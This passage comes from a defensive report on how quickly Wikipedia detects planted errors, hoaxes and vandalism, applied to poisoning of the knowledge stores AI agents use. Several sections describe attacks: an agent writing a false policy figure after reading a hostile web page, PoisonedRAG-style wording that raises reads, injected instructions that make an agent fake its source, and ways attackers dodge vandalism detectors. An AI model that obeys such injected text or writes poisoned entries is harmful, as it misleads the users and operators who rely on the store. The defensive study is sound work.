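Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, because they then know how many there are to find. Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted several in Wikipedia in 2004, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). In late 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus added false statements to articles about philosophers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of these within 48 hours, with a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes. The median must cover only the corrected errors, since at least half were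 still there after 48 hours. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists the uncorrected ones as "Not fixed", including a false claim that Bertrand Russell published a volume of poetry under a pseudonym.

The two tests may differ because an editor who finds one false statement often checks everything else the same person changed. Magnus tried to prevent that, so his figures are closer to the chance that editors notice a single false statement on its own. He repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) and got surprisingly similar results, despite many changes in the site and its community.

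Errors can last much longer when they look well sourced. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals retracted before or after Wikipedia cited them. Of these, 71.6% needed repair, and the problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. A repair counted only if an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the article's main text, so a notice in the reference list was not enough. By October 2024, articles that cited retracted papers without saying so had received over 250 million views, although many of those readers would never have reached the sentence containing the citation.

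The delay is striking because anyone can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper. However, editors added most of the problem citations before the papers were retracted, so there was no new edit for patrollers to inspect when the retractions happened. Citations tended to be repaired sooner if they were flagged by a bot that matches Wikipedia's references against retractions. Citations to heavily cited papers took longer to be repaired, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

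### Hoaxes that last

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 entirely made-up Wikipedia articles. Each had passed through the site's check of new pages, in which trusted volunteers look at 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. They measured how long each article survived after that check before someone flagged it as a hoax.

Volunteers flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the check and 92% within a day. Detection then slowed sharply. The share flagged reached 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. One that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

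Most Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. The median was three views a day, but 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. One article, about an invented "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" award for five years.

To see what helped a hoax last, the researchers selected 301 hoaxes that survived at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that failed the first check and with genuine articles created on the same days.

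| | Genuine article | Long-lived hoax | Hoax caught at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Name appeared in another article beforehand | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

The long-lived hoaxes looked like proper articles, with about as many links as the genuine ones and nearly twice as many words. But other articles had seldom mentioned their subjects before the hoaxes were created. For 24% of the long-lived hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Anonymous users had added 45% of the hoaxes' first mentions, and the researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves.

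People who were shown a hoax next to a genuine article, and could not search the web, correctly identified the hoax only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier that also used the author's record and mentions elsewhere scored 86%. The readers tended to trust good formatting, which is a weaker sign of care now that a language model can produce it in seconds.

The study includes only hoaxes that somebody eventually found. It also covers only wholly invented articles, not false facts inside true ones, because Wikipedia has no way to label a single sentence as a hoax. Volunteers check invented articles when they appear on a list of new pages, but a changed number on an old page doesn't appear on that list, so the 92% figure is probably too optimistic for false-fact poisoning.

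### Repair times with and without bots

Quick and slow removals come from different kinds of work. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, distinguishes four speeds at which bad edits are caught. Filters stop some before publication, and bots and patrollers catch others within seconds or minutes. The rest remain until an editor comes across them, usually after days and sometimes after years.

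ClueBot NG, one of Wikipedia's most active anti-vandalism bots, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a stretch. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared these periods with normal operation and found that the overall time to revert almost doubled while the bot was down. People and other tools eventually reverted the bad edits that the bot would have caught, but far more slowly. If pages kept the same number of visitors, readers would have seen those edits roughly twice as often.

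A bot can also become less effective while it keeps running. Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, found that the bot's daily reverts had fallen from 1,500–2,500 in its first years to 150–200 by 2023. The volunteer who maintained it had made no notable change to its settings. He suspected that limits on its computing power since a move to new servers were partly responsible, and found that one of its processes had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days. Better edits and stronger filters might also explain some of the decline. An operator who relies on an automatic monitor should therefore track how much it catches and test it with known bad entries to see whether a drop means less poison or a failing monitor.

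Recent repair times depend strongly on how obvious the problem is. *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024) covers 142,538 edits to articles about the 2024 US elections. Editors and bots reverted 9.49% of them, in a median time of 92 minutes, but a quarter of the reverts took more than 19 hours. For edits that a model had scored as very likely to need reverting, the median was under two minutes. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on the pages of US politicians during that election cycle, where problem edits that looked less risky could persist for long periods.

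Smaller communities tend to revert bad edits more slowly. Pablo (2025), in *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, found that low-quality edits to articles about India's 2024 election took a median of three minutes to revert on English Wikipedia and two hours on Hindi Wikipedia. In English, 82% of such edits were reverted, compared with 69% in Hindi. The Hindi edition had no bot reverting these edits, which could explain the difference, but so could its much smaller number of editors. A company's internal wiki probably resembles the Hindi edition more than the English one, and may have nobody checking edits.

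### Poisoned reads as a formula

For a store that agents read, exposure is the rate of reading multiplied by the time the bad entry stays readable:

$$E = r\,(L+D)$$

$E$ is the number of poisoned reads, and $r$ is how many times agents retrieve the entry per hour. $L$ is the detection latency, and $D$ is the removal delay, the time from identifying the entry until agents can no longer retrieve it. If $r$ varies during the day, the operator adds up the reads hour by hour instead.

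On a wiki, the person who spots an error usually reverts it at once, so $D$ is close to zero. But some problems get a warning label first and a repair later. *Timely quality problem resolution in peer production systems* (Mathiassen and Jabr, 2025) measured how long 4,473 Wikipedia quality problems took to clean up after detection. In a company, most poisoned reads can happen during this delay. Suppose agents retrieve an entry 200 times an hour, and a monitor flags it after three minutes, but the only person with permission to delete it starts work 12 hours later. The entry causes 10 poisoned reads before detection and 2,400 after it. Copies in caches and summaries can extend the delay.

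The table applies the same rate of 200 reads an hour to repair times from Wikipedia. The 2.8-minute figure is for cases where vandals deleted all or nearly all of a page. It comes from a 2004 study by Viégas and colleagues, which Priedhorsky and colleagues cite.

| Time before repair | Case | Poisoned reads at 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 minutes | Median for mass deletions, 2004 | 9 |
| 92 minutes | Median for reverted edits, US election articles, 2024 | 306 |
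| 2 hours 15 minutes | Median for planted errors that editors caught, 2007 | 450 |
| 35 hours | "Message", 2006 | 7,000 |
| 1,344 days | Median for problem citations of retracted papers | 6.5 million |

The last row is an unrealistic forecast, since few entries stay that popular for years. But it does show that repair times vary enough to matter more than almost any plausible difference in popularity.

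The median repair time is also a poor guide to the expected number of poisoned reads, which depends on the average time before repair. A few long cases can make that average very large. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, printed a small study of vandalism in 100 randomly chosen articles, with every repair time listed. The median of the 23 repaired cases was four minutes, but the average works out at just over five days because one case lasted 106 days, 89% of the total repair time. At 200 reads an hour, the median gives 13 poisoned reads per incident and the average gives about 24,800. Readers criticised the sampling, and two further cases had no repair time because nobody had fixed them, so neither number is a good estimate for Wikipedia. The study's author argued that with a tail this long no sample average means anything. A defender can therefore prevent far more poisoned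 reads by limiting the longest repair times than by speeding up repairs that are already fast.

Reads by agents are easier to count than reads of Wikipedia were. A retrieval system can log which version of which entry it returned to which agent, so an operator who finds a poisoned entry can count exactly how often agents read it. Retrieval also changes what $r$ means, because agents receive only the passages that match their questions. A false sentence in a popular document may therefore reach few of them. But an attacker can increase reads by wording an entry to match common questions, as in *PoisonedRAG*. The poisoned entry can then have a much higher reading rate than the honest entry it displaces.

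### Readers that do not complain

Readers of a wiki can also correct its errors. Suppose one human reader in 100 notices and corrects a certain error, and nobody else is checking for it. On average, the error gets about 100 views before it disappears, whether the page is popular or obscure, because a popular page gets views faster and so is corrected sooner.

Now suppose that agents read the page as well and never report anything. With $h$ human reads and $a$ agent reads per hour, and a chance $q$ that a human reader fixes the error, the expected exposure is

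$$E=\frac{h+a}{h\,q}=\frac{1}{q}\left(1+\frac{a}{h}\right)$$

This gives 100 reads with no agents, 200 with as many agents as people, and 1,000 with nine agents for every person. If people stop visiting because their agents visit for them, $h$ approaches zero and this kind of detection stops. "Message" was an early example of a page with a huge audience and almost nobody inclined to edit it.

Real readers are less reliable than this model assumes. Kumar and colleagues tested whether hoaxes last for a constant number of views and found that they don't. Hoaxes that survived longer had collected more views, even though they had fewer per day. A likely reason is that $q$ varies between errors and is smallest for well-made ones, so a large audience gives less protection against the errors a careful attacker would write.

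Machines also read different pages than people do. In slides on its traffic in 2025, Wikimedia noted that crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, request any page, including unpopular ones. A list of pages ranked by human visits would therefore miss some that machines read often. Unpopular pages also have the fewest people watching them.

### Finding errors without human readers

One remedy is to restore the missing complaints. An operator can give agents a way to report an entry that contradicts another retrieved entry or the result of an action, and can attach the entry's identifier to each answer so that a user's complaint can be traced to its source. Reporting takes little effort and can cover any part of the store. But agents can report only the contradictions they encounter, and users are less likely to report errors that benefit them. If a shop's agent wrongly allows 90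 days for returns instead of 30, few customers will object. Attackers can also file false reports, so a report should trigger a check rather than delete the entry automatically.

Planted test queries can catch a false entry that nobody has noticed. The operator keeps a list of questions and their correct answers outside the store and puts the questions to the system at regular intervals. If the shop tests its return period once an hour, and its agents look it up 200 times an hour, they will read a false figure about 100 times on average, and at most 200, before a test catches it. Any delay in removing the entry adds to both numbers. The test queries should use the wording of real questions, since a false entry can rank first for one phrasing and not appear for another.

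This works only for facts that somebody has listed. It suits prices, policies and safety limits, where the list is short and an error can do serious harm. It would not have caught the false playlist count in Karunanidhi's experiment, or the planted preferences that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, which showed up only when the conversation turned to a particular subject.

Operators can also test reviewers by planting errors, as Magnus did. If they plant 50 false entries and reviewers find 20 within two days, the two-day detection rate for errors of that kind is about 40%. This rate accounts for errors that nobody found, which a list of past repairs leaves out. The false entries should appear in the reviewers' queue but not in the index that working agents search, or the test itself will cause poisoned reads.

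A third approach is to direct reviewers to the entries that agents read most. Priedhorsky and colleagues proposed having several people look at every edit within seconds, or having several people keep each article on their watchlists. They estimated that one look at each of 280,000 daily edits, at 30 seconds per edit, would take 28,000 volunteers working five minutes a day. Reviewing every edit would still miss the retracted papers, where the text stayed the same while the facts changed. Ranking entries by the number of times agents have read them since anyone last checked them takes less reviewer time. Entries that agents read often and people seldom edit rise to the top, and "Message" would have been one of them.

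Adding a fixed review threshold to the ranking limits how many times a false entry is read. Suppose a person checks each entry after every 500 reads. If the check always catches a false entry, no entry causes more than 500 poisoned reads before detection. If each check has an independent chance $p$ of catching it, the expected number is at most $500/p$, or 1,000 when $p$ is one half. The checks are independent only if reviewers bring new evidence each time. A second reviewer who reads the same plausible sentence without opening its source will probably make the same mistake as the first.

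At a threshold of 500 reads, a store that returns 100,000 entries a day would need 200 checks a day, or nearly 17 hours of work if each takes five minutes. Raising the threshold to 5,000 cuts the work to under two hours but allows ten times as many reads of a poisoned entry before it is checked. An entry that agents read 200 times an hour would reach the 500-read threshold in two and a half hours, while one with three reads a day, like the typical surviving hoax, would take five and a half months. That delay is reasonable if a wrong answer does little harm. For the dose of a rarely used drug, even one poisoned read may be too many, so the entry needs a check on a fixed date however few agents have read it.

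## Signals in the edit history that reveal bad contributions

Read counts show where an error would do the most harm, but not which entries are wrong. To find those, wikis use software that estimates how likely each new edit is to be bad. The software looks for things that often went with bad edits in the past, such as swear words, a new account or a page that vandals often target. It seldom checks whether a statement is true.

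Most research on Wikipedia vandalism has been about this kind of detection. In *Research on Wikipedia Vandalism*, Tramullas, Garrido-Picazo and Sánchez-Casabón (2016) reviewed 67 papers, 40 of which were about detecting vandalism. They suggested that researchers should specify which type of vandalism they study. Otherwise, a single accuracy figure may cover both blanked pages and wrong dates.

### Four kinds of signal

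The oldest signals are in the text. The first machine-learning detector for Wikipedia, from 2008, used 16 features, mostly to catch vulgar words and strings of nonsense (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, 2017). Later detectors also measured features such as the share of capital letters and the length of the longest word. An attacker can easily avoid all of these signals by writing an ordinary sentence, such as "Returns: 90 days".

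Metadata describes the circumstances of an edit, such as the time, the age of the account, the number of characters changed and the length of the editor's comment. On Wikipedia, whether the editor was logged in has been a strong signal. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors reverted 28% of the anonymous edits in its sample from the first half of 2022, compared with 8% of all edits. But an attacker can register an account in a minute, or register 50 today and leave them idle for months until they look established. The attacker also writes the comment, so it can be false. In one example from the study, somebody added a line about "your ugly face" to the article on balaclavas and gave the reason as "grammar".

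Behaviour signals are which pages an editor changes, in what order and how fast. Vandals tend to move quickly to pages they have never edited, and they seldom join discussions. To look normal, an attacker has to wait between edits and make some harmless ones. A person has to spend time doing this for each account, but a script can do it for hundreds of accounts at once.

Page history records earlier activity on a page, such as how many people edit it and how often they have reverted changes. An attacker can't alter that record but can pick a page with a clean one. Such a page can still have many readers. The page "Message", for example, had a huge audience and hardly any edits.

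None of these studies measured how hard the signals are to fake, so the difficulty levels above are estimates. A long record of contributions that other editors kept, which is the basis of author reputation, seems hard to fake. Publishing a detector also makes it easier to evade. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a newer model for finding vandalism in Wikidata, warns that people could use its open code and data to design edits that get past it.

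### From signals to a score

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. To build one that detects vandalism, developers collect past edits, note which ones editors reverted, and turn each edit into a list of numbers called features. The program learns which combinations of features went with reverts and gives each new edit a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system either reverts edits that score above it or queues them for review.

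Trokhymovych and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for 47 languages, using 8.6 million edits. Their software first separates each edit into inserted, removed and changed text. Three language models, trained on past edits, each score one of these types. A fourth scores the page's title, because editors revert changes to some subjects more often than others. A final classifier, made of many small decision trees, combines these scores with the metadata, using 137 features in all.

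The researchers tested the system on edits from the following week. They measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad edit above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also measured precision at the threshold where the classifier caught 75% of the bad edits. ORES is the older system Wikipedia used at the time.

| Features used | AUC | Precision when catching 75% |
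|---|---|---|
| Edit metadata and type of change | 0.82 | 18% |
| The same, plus language models | 0.84 | 20% |
| The same, plus facts about the user | 0.87 | 27% |
| All of these | 0.88 | 28% |
| ORES, for comparison | 0.84 | 22% |

The third row leaves out the language models, so the table shows that facts about the user helped more than reading the text did. One reason is that only 56% of the edits in the test changed any ordinary text, while the rest changed things like references and images. Even a crude rule that flags every anonymous edit reaches an AUC of 0.75.

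Judging edits by who made them penalizes honest newcomers. ORES flagged anonymous edits 20 times as often as registered ones, although editors reverted them only about 8 times as often. The new model flagged them 9.5 times as often.

A high score predicts only that an edit will be reverted, and a lie that nobody reverted enters the training data as a good edit. On Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's database of facts, for example, Heindorf and colleagues had 198,147 edits labelled as vandalism and estimated that about 800,000 other acts of vandalism had gone unlabelled.

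### Why a good detector raises many false alarms

Suppose a knowledge base receives 10,000 edits, and 5% of them are bad. A detector catches 75% of the bad edits but also flags 15% of the good ones. It therefore flags 375 bad edits and 1,425 good ones. Only 21% of its 1,800 flags are correct, because good edits outnumber bad ones 19 to 1.

In general, the share of flagged edits that are bad is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

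where $b$ is the base rate (the share of all edits that are bad), $r$ is the share of bad edits that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of good edits that it wrongly flags. If half of all edits were bad, the same detector's flags would be correct 83% of the time. If one edit in a thousand were bad, they would be correct 0.5% of the time. A test on equal numbers of good and bad edits can therefore make a detector look much better than it will be in use.

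Real wikis show the same effect. In May 2025, Wikimedia staff calculated the thresholds at which their language-agnostic revert-risk model would flag about 15% of good edits on each of 19 Wikipedias. The results below come from Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis to deploy recent*.

| Wikipedia | Edits that editors reverted | Share of these that the model flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that were correct |
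|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 11.3% | 85% | 77,423 | 42% |
| Macedonian | 4.6% | 75% | 6,382 | 19% |
| Telugu | 1.2% | 77% | 13,626 | 6% |
| Hausa | 1.5% | 32% | 19,264 | 3% |

The model caught about the same share of bad edits in Telugu as in Macedonian, but its flags in Telugu were much less likely to be correct because bad edits were only a quarter as common there. In Hausa, the model was also worse at finding bad edits. Some of the false alarms may have been bad edits that nobody had reverted.

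The thresholds ranged from 0.11 on Welsh Wikipedia to 0.94 on Malayalam Wikipedia. A score of 0.8 means different things on different wikis, so a company can't copy a threshold from someone else's knowledge base.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with the flags. In the example with 10,000 edits, reviewers who read only the 1,800 flagged edits see three-quarters of the bad ones while reading less than a fifth of the total. But if the system reverts every flagged edit automatically, it removes 1,425 good edits along with 375 bad ones. For 90% of the reverts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only 0.44% of the good edits while still catching as many bad ones. In practice, operators raise the threshold for flagging, which lets more bad edits through.

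### STiki, ClueBot NG and VEWS

Two well-known Wikipedia tools differ in whether a person reviews suspicious edits before they are reverted. STiki scored edits by their metadata, the editor's record and some features of the text, then showed the suspicious ones to trusted users, who decided what to do. ClueBot NG scores edits with a neural network and reverts the worst ones automatically.

In *VEWS*, Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) tried to identify vandals instead of bad edits. Their data covered 770,040 edits by 17,027 accounts that Wikipedia's administrators had blocked for vandalism and 16,549 others chosen at random. Their system used only the pages each person edited, how those pages were connected, and the time between edits, without the text or any reverts.

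The best clue was a new user's first edit. Among ordinary users, 65% started on a meta-page, such as an article's discussion page, but only 10% of vandals did. The first edit alone was enough to classify 77.4% of the accounts correctly. Speed was a weaker clue. Vandals made 35% of their edits within 15 minutes of the previous one, compared with 30% for ordinary users.

With all its features, VEWS classified 87.8% of accounts correctly. Counting an account as a vandal once ClueBot NG had reverted one of its edits gave 71.4%, and using STiki's scores gave 74%. The comparison favours VEWS because the other two tools were built to judge edits, not accounts. Combining all three gave 90.8%. In 44% of cases, VEWS flagged the vandal about two edits before any person or tool first reverted them. It also found 3,746 vandals that ClueBot NG never reverted, but missed 1,119 that ClueBot NG caught.

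About half of the accounts in this test belonged to vandals. Suppose that only 5% of a store's new accounts do, and that VEWS correctly classifies 88% of each group. Among 1,000 new accounts, it would flag 44 vandals and 114 innocent people, so a flag is better used to prompt a review of someone's edits than to block them.

### The Wikidata contest of 2017

Wikidata resembles an agent's fact store more closely than Wikipedia does, because it holds short statements such as a person's date of birth. In 2017, Heindorf and colleagues ran a contest to detect vandalism there as it arrived. The competing programs received edits in order and could see at most 16 edits ahead. An edit counted as vandalism if a trusted editor had undone it with a special tool, and only about 0.1% of the 10.4 million test edits met that definition. When the organisers checked a sample by hand, 86% of the edits labelled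 as vandalism really were vandalism.

Five teams entered, all building on the organisers' detector, WDVD. It used 27 features of an edit's content, such as bad words and unusual characters, and 20 features of its context, such as the user's location and record, the item's popularity, and warning tags from Wikidata's filters. The table compares three of the systems at a threshold of 0.5.

| System | AUC | Vandalism caught | Share of flags that were correct |
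|---|---|---|---|
| Buffaloberry (winner) | 0.947 | 26% | 68% |
| WDVD (organisers) | 0.932 | 15% | 78% |
| Loganberry | 0.920 | 77% | 1.1% |

The systems have similar AUCs but would be very different to work with. Loganberry raised about 90 false alarms for every correct flag, while WDVD's flags were usually correct but missed 85% of the vandalism. Accuracy is even less informative than AUC here. WDVD classified 99.91% of edits correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would have classified 99.89% correctly.

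All the systems did worse on the edits that most resemble deliberate poisoning. The organisers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it goes from catching few bad edits to catching them all. The winning system scored 0.61 on edits by unregistered users but only 0.05 on edits by registered users, whose vandalism seemed subtler. Bad edits may also have been rarer among registered users, which alone would lower the score. The same system scored 0.63 on names and descriptions, where vandals often insert bad words, and 0.36 on factual statements, where they insert wrong facts.

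Heindorf and colleagues suggested checking whether a new value is plausible given the rest of the database. They also cited two earlier systems that used search engines to check whether Wikipedia edits were correct. Those systems did better than previous methods, but their developers had tested them only on small datasets, and they would be hard to run on hundreds of millions of edits.

On June 19, 2016, a highly trusted user accidentally made 1,287 slightly wrong edits with an automatic tool, a mistake an agent could easily repeat. These edits made up 12% of all the bad edits in the contest's two-month test, and the detectors handled them badly. Without them, the winner's AUC would have been 0.988 instead of 0.947.

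### Revert-risk models and Automoderator today

Wikimedia now uses revert-risk models to highlight suspicious edits for patrollers and to run Automoderator, which reverts edits automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* shows that in late 2025 Automoderator was running on the Turkish, Indonesian, Bengali, Azerbaijani, Chinese, Spanish, Afrikaans and Vietnamese Wikipedias. Ukrainian Wikipedia had turned it off after reviewing its false positives.

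All of these wikis used the language-agnostic model. In March 2026, Wikimedia also offered most of them the multilingual model that Trokhymovych and colleagues designed, which it expected to catch more bad edits with fewer mistakes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *set AutoModeratorMultiLingualRevertRisk with available wikis*, Bengali Wikipedia switched first, but a fault then stopped the new model from working there. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix duplicate log entries in Automoderator* (2026) describes Italian Wikipedia testing Automoderator in May in a mode that only logs what it would have done. A company could test a detector on its own knowledge base this way before letting it delete anything.

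Wikimedia advises wikis to start the multilingual model at a threshold of about 0.99 and lower it while checking for mistakes. A trial on Simple English Wikipedia shows why. Staff had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia data that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* reports that, at that threshold, the model would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits from the last week of January 2026, while people and bots had reverted only 509 in total. At least 70 of the model's reverts, or 12%, would therefore have removed edits that no person or bot had reverted. A staff member doubted that editors had missed so many bad edits and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for Simple English Wikipedia.

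These tests compare the models with what editors reverted and don't report separate results for fluent machine-written edits. The closest recent evidence is *Seeing Like an AI*, a paper covered in Bri (2026) that tested whether language models could spot biased Wikipedia edits. They were right 64% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. If they were equally accurate on biased and unbiased edits, and 5% of edits were biased, only about 9% of their flags would be correct. When the language models rewrote biased edits, people judged the results more neutral and more fluent than human edits. The paper didn't test false facts, but it suggests that polished machine text can make a good impression on reviewers.

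### When the writers are agents

Most of Wikipedia's signals depend on differences between careless and careful people. Many of these differences disappear with agents, because an honest agent and a hijacked one may run on the same model and write equally well.

| Signal | In a store that agents write to |
|---|---|
| Vulgarity, nonsense, bad spelling | Mostly disappears |
| Fast edits, odd hours | Disappears, since every agent is fast and works at any hour |
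| Anonymous or registered | Little use if all agents share one service account |
| First edit on a discussion page | Easy to script, and many stores have no such pages |
| Edit comment | A model can write a plausible one every time |
| Sudden burst of writes | Still useful when compared with the same agent's usual rate |
| Earlier reverts of the entry | Still useful if the store keeps versions and someone reverts errors |
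| Conflict with other entries | Still useful, and easier to check in short factual entries |

Existing models would also run outside the conditions they were built for. Trokhymovych and colleagues and the Wikidata organisers left bot edits out of their data, so their classifiers learned only from edits credited to people. Wikimedia's code for Automoderator skips newly created pages, and the multilingual model's training data excluded them, but in many agent memories almost every write creates a new entry.

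A private store would have trouble training its own model to detect bad edits because it would have too few examples. If agents make 1,000 writes a week and one in a thousand is bad, the store will collect about 50 bad examples a year, and only if someone finds them all. Trokhymovych and colleagues had several hundred thousand examples from Wikipedia's editors. Until a store has enough examples, its operator will probably do better with simple rules and planted errors.

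An agent memory could easily collect some of the missing evidence by logging each edit's author, time, previous version and any later revert, as a wiki does. Judging from the designs described earlier, many agent memories probably don't log these details.

Agents also leave traces that people don't, because the software that runs an agent can record which tool supplied a piece of text, which page it came from, what task the agent was doing and which version of the model it was using. An operator can compare an entry with its source page to check whether the agent copied it correctly. If one model version starts making a certain mistake, the operator can find everything that version wrote. The operator can also use the task to spot edits that are out of place, such as a change to company policy made while the agent was answering a customer's question. Agents that retrieve an entry can use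 its source to decide how much to trust it.

These traces are reliable only if the model can't write them itself. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent name a respectable source. The software around the model should fill them in, and agents should not have permission to change them later.

### A minimum edit record

The record below is the author's inference from this evidence, not a published standard. It contains what an operator would need to use the signals that still work. The example is again the false return period on the shop's wiki, but this time an agent wrote it after reading a hostile web page.

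| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, version and previous version | Returns policy, version 8, replacing version 7 | Restoring the old text |
| Exact change | "30 days" to "90 days" | Finding changes to important figures |
| Time, from the store's own clock | 14:02 on March 3 | Finding bursts and counting later reads |
| Agent's account and the person responsible | Customer assistant 12, support manager | Comparing with the account's past writes |
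| Model and version | The exact version running at the time | Finding other writes with the same fault |
| Tool that supplied the content | Web browser | Separating outside text from staff decisions |
| Source, with a saved copy or fingerprint | A product review page, as fetched | Checking the entry against its source |
| Task identifier | A customer's question about a kettle | Spotting writes that don't fit the task |
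| Other entries the agent had just read | Three entries, with versions | Tracing errors copied from other entries |
| What happened later | Flagged, reverted or confirmed, and by whom | Measuring detectors and training new ones |

The record shows that a change to a policy figure came from a web page read during a customer's chat, and a simple rule could send any such change to a person for review. This also eases the base-rate problem. If only 10 of a week's 1,000 writes change a policy figure, a person can check them all, and it hardly matters that most are fine.

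The record takes little space. Apart from saved text and source pages, its fields should need only a few hundred bytes, compared with about 4,000 for a typical embedding of a thousand numbers. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the task may reveal what a customer asked. Storing an identifier in the record and keeping the conversation elsewhere under tighter access would reduce that risk.

The rule would miss an attacker who took over the support manager's own account and edited the policy document directly. Every field and the text itself would then look normal, but the record would still show what else that account had changed.

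## Author reputation computed from edits that survive

An author's record is harder to fake than an edit comment because other people supply part of it. Reputation is a score computed from that record to predict the quality of the author's next contribution. Sites such as eBay compute it from the ratings that users give each other. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, computed it from the revision history alone. In their system, an author gains reputation when later editors keep the author's changes and loses it when they soon undo them.

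Ratings are easy to abuse because anyone can give a rival a bad mark. In this system, a user who wants to hurt a rival has to revert the rival's edit, and loses reputation if other editors restore it.

### How an edit earns or loses reputation

The software goes through a wiki's edits in the order people made them. It treats each new version of a page as a judgement on the versions just before it, and adjusts the earlier authors' reputations. Authors can't judge their own work, and if someone saves several versions in a row, only the last one counts.

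Each judgement has two parts. Text life is the share of the author's added words that are still on the page, checked in up to ten later versions. Edit life measures whether the next three versions kept the author's change as a whole, including deletions and reordering. Without edit life, an editor who removed vandalism would gain no reputation, because a revert adds no new words.

Edit life depends on a measure called revision quality:

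$$q=\frac{d(i,k)-d(j,k)}{d(i,j)}$$

Here $i$ is the earlier version, $j$ is the version produced by the edit being judged, $k$ is a later version, and $d$ is the distance between two versions, counted roughly in words inserted, deleted or moved. The numerator is how much closer the edit brought the page to version $k$, and the denominator is the size of the edit.

Suppose an employee adds a ten-word sentence to the shop's returns page, so $d(i,j)=10$. If the next editor keeps the sentence and corrects a comma elsewhere, a change small enough to ignore, the later version is ten words from the old page and zero from the employee's, so $q=(10-0)/10=+1$. If the next editor removes the sentence, the later version is identical to the old page, and $q=(0-10)/10=-1$. If the next editor rewrites all ten words, each replaced word counts as half a word of distance, so $q=(10-5)/10=+0.5$, and authors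 therefore still gain when others improve their work.

The number of points also depends on the size of the edit and the reputation of the judge. The software multiplies the points by $\log(1+R)$, where $R$ is the judge's reputation, which ranges from 0.1 for a newcomer to about 22,000. A top editor's judgement counts about 105 times as much as a newcomer's. Without the logarithm it would count 220,000 times as much, and long-standing editors would outweigh everyone else. If all judges counted equally, good editors would risk too much reputation whenever they fought a vandal who reverted them back.

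Under the paper's settings, with judges of equal standing, a reverted insertion lowers its author's reputation as much as two or three kept insertions of the same length raise it. The penalty depends on how much text changed, regardless of how much harm the edit did. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" replaces a single word, so the penalty when it is reverted is only about a sixth of that for a clumsy ten-word sentence.

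### What the score predicted

Adler and de Alfaro tuned the settings on Italian Wikipedia and tested them on 4.8 million versions of pages from French Wikipedia. They compared each author's reputation at the time of an edit with what later happened to the edit. They called an edit short-lived if the next few versions undid nearly all of it, and an author low-reputation if their reputation was in the bottom fifth of the logarithmic scale. All the figures give more weight to larger edits.

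| French Wikipedia | Registered authors only | Anonymous authors included |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived share of all edits | 5.7% | about 21% |
| Short-lived share of low-reputation authors' edits (precision) | 23.9% | 48.9% |
| Share of short-lived edits that low-reputation authors made (recall) | 32.2% | 82.9% |
| Low-reputation authors' rate compared with the average | 4.2 times | 2.35 times |

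Most of the jump in recall in the second column comes from what is in effect a blanket rule against people without accounts. The algorithm can't tell anonymous authors apart, so it permanently gives all of them the newcomer's score of 0.1. Judging by the published figures, anonymous authors made about nine-tenths of the short-lived edits that a low score caught. Although the second column looks much better, its advantage over the average is smaller.

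The 48.9% should be compared with the 21%, since both include anonymous authors. *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, a later set of slides by de Alfaro, Pye and Adler, compares it instead with the 5.7%, which excludes them, and this makes the difference look almost ninefold.

Even among registered authors, inexperience may explain much of the effect. Using an author's number of past edits as the reputation score gave 21.6% precision and 28.3% recall on French Wikipedia, not far below the full algorithm. Adler and de Alfaro suggest that this works because people whose edits keep getting reverted tend to leave or start a new account, so few of them build up a high count. They expect the count would become useless once people knew it mattered, because anyone can inflate it with needless edits.

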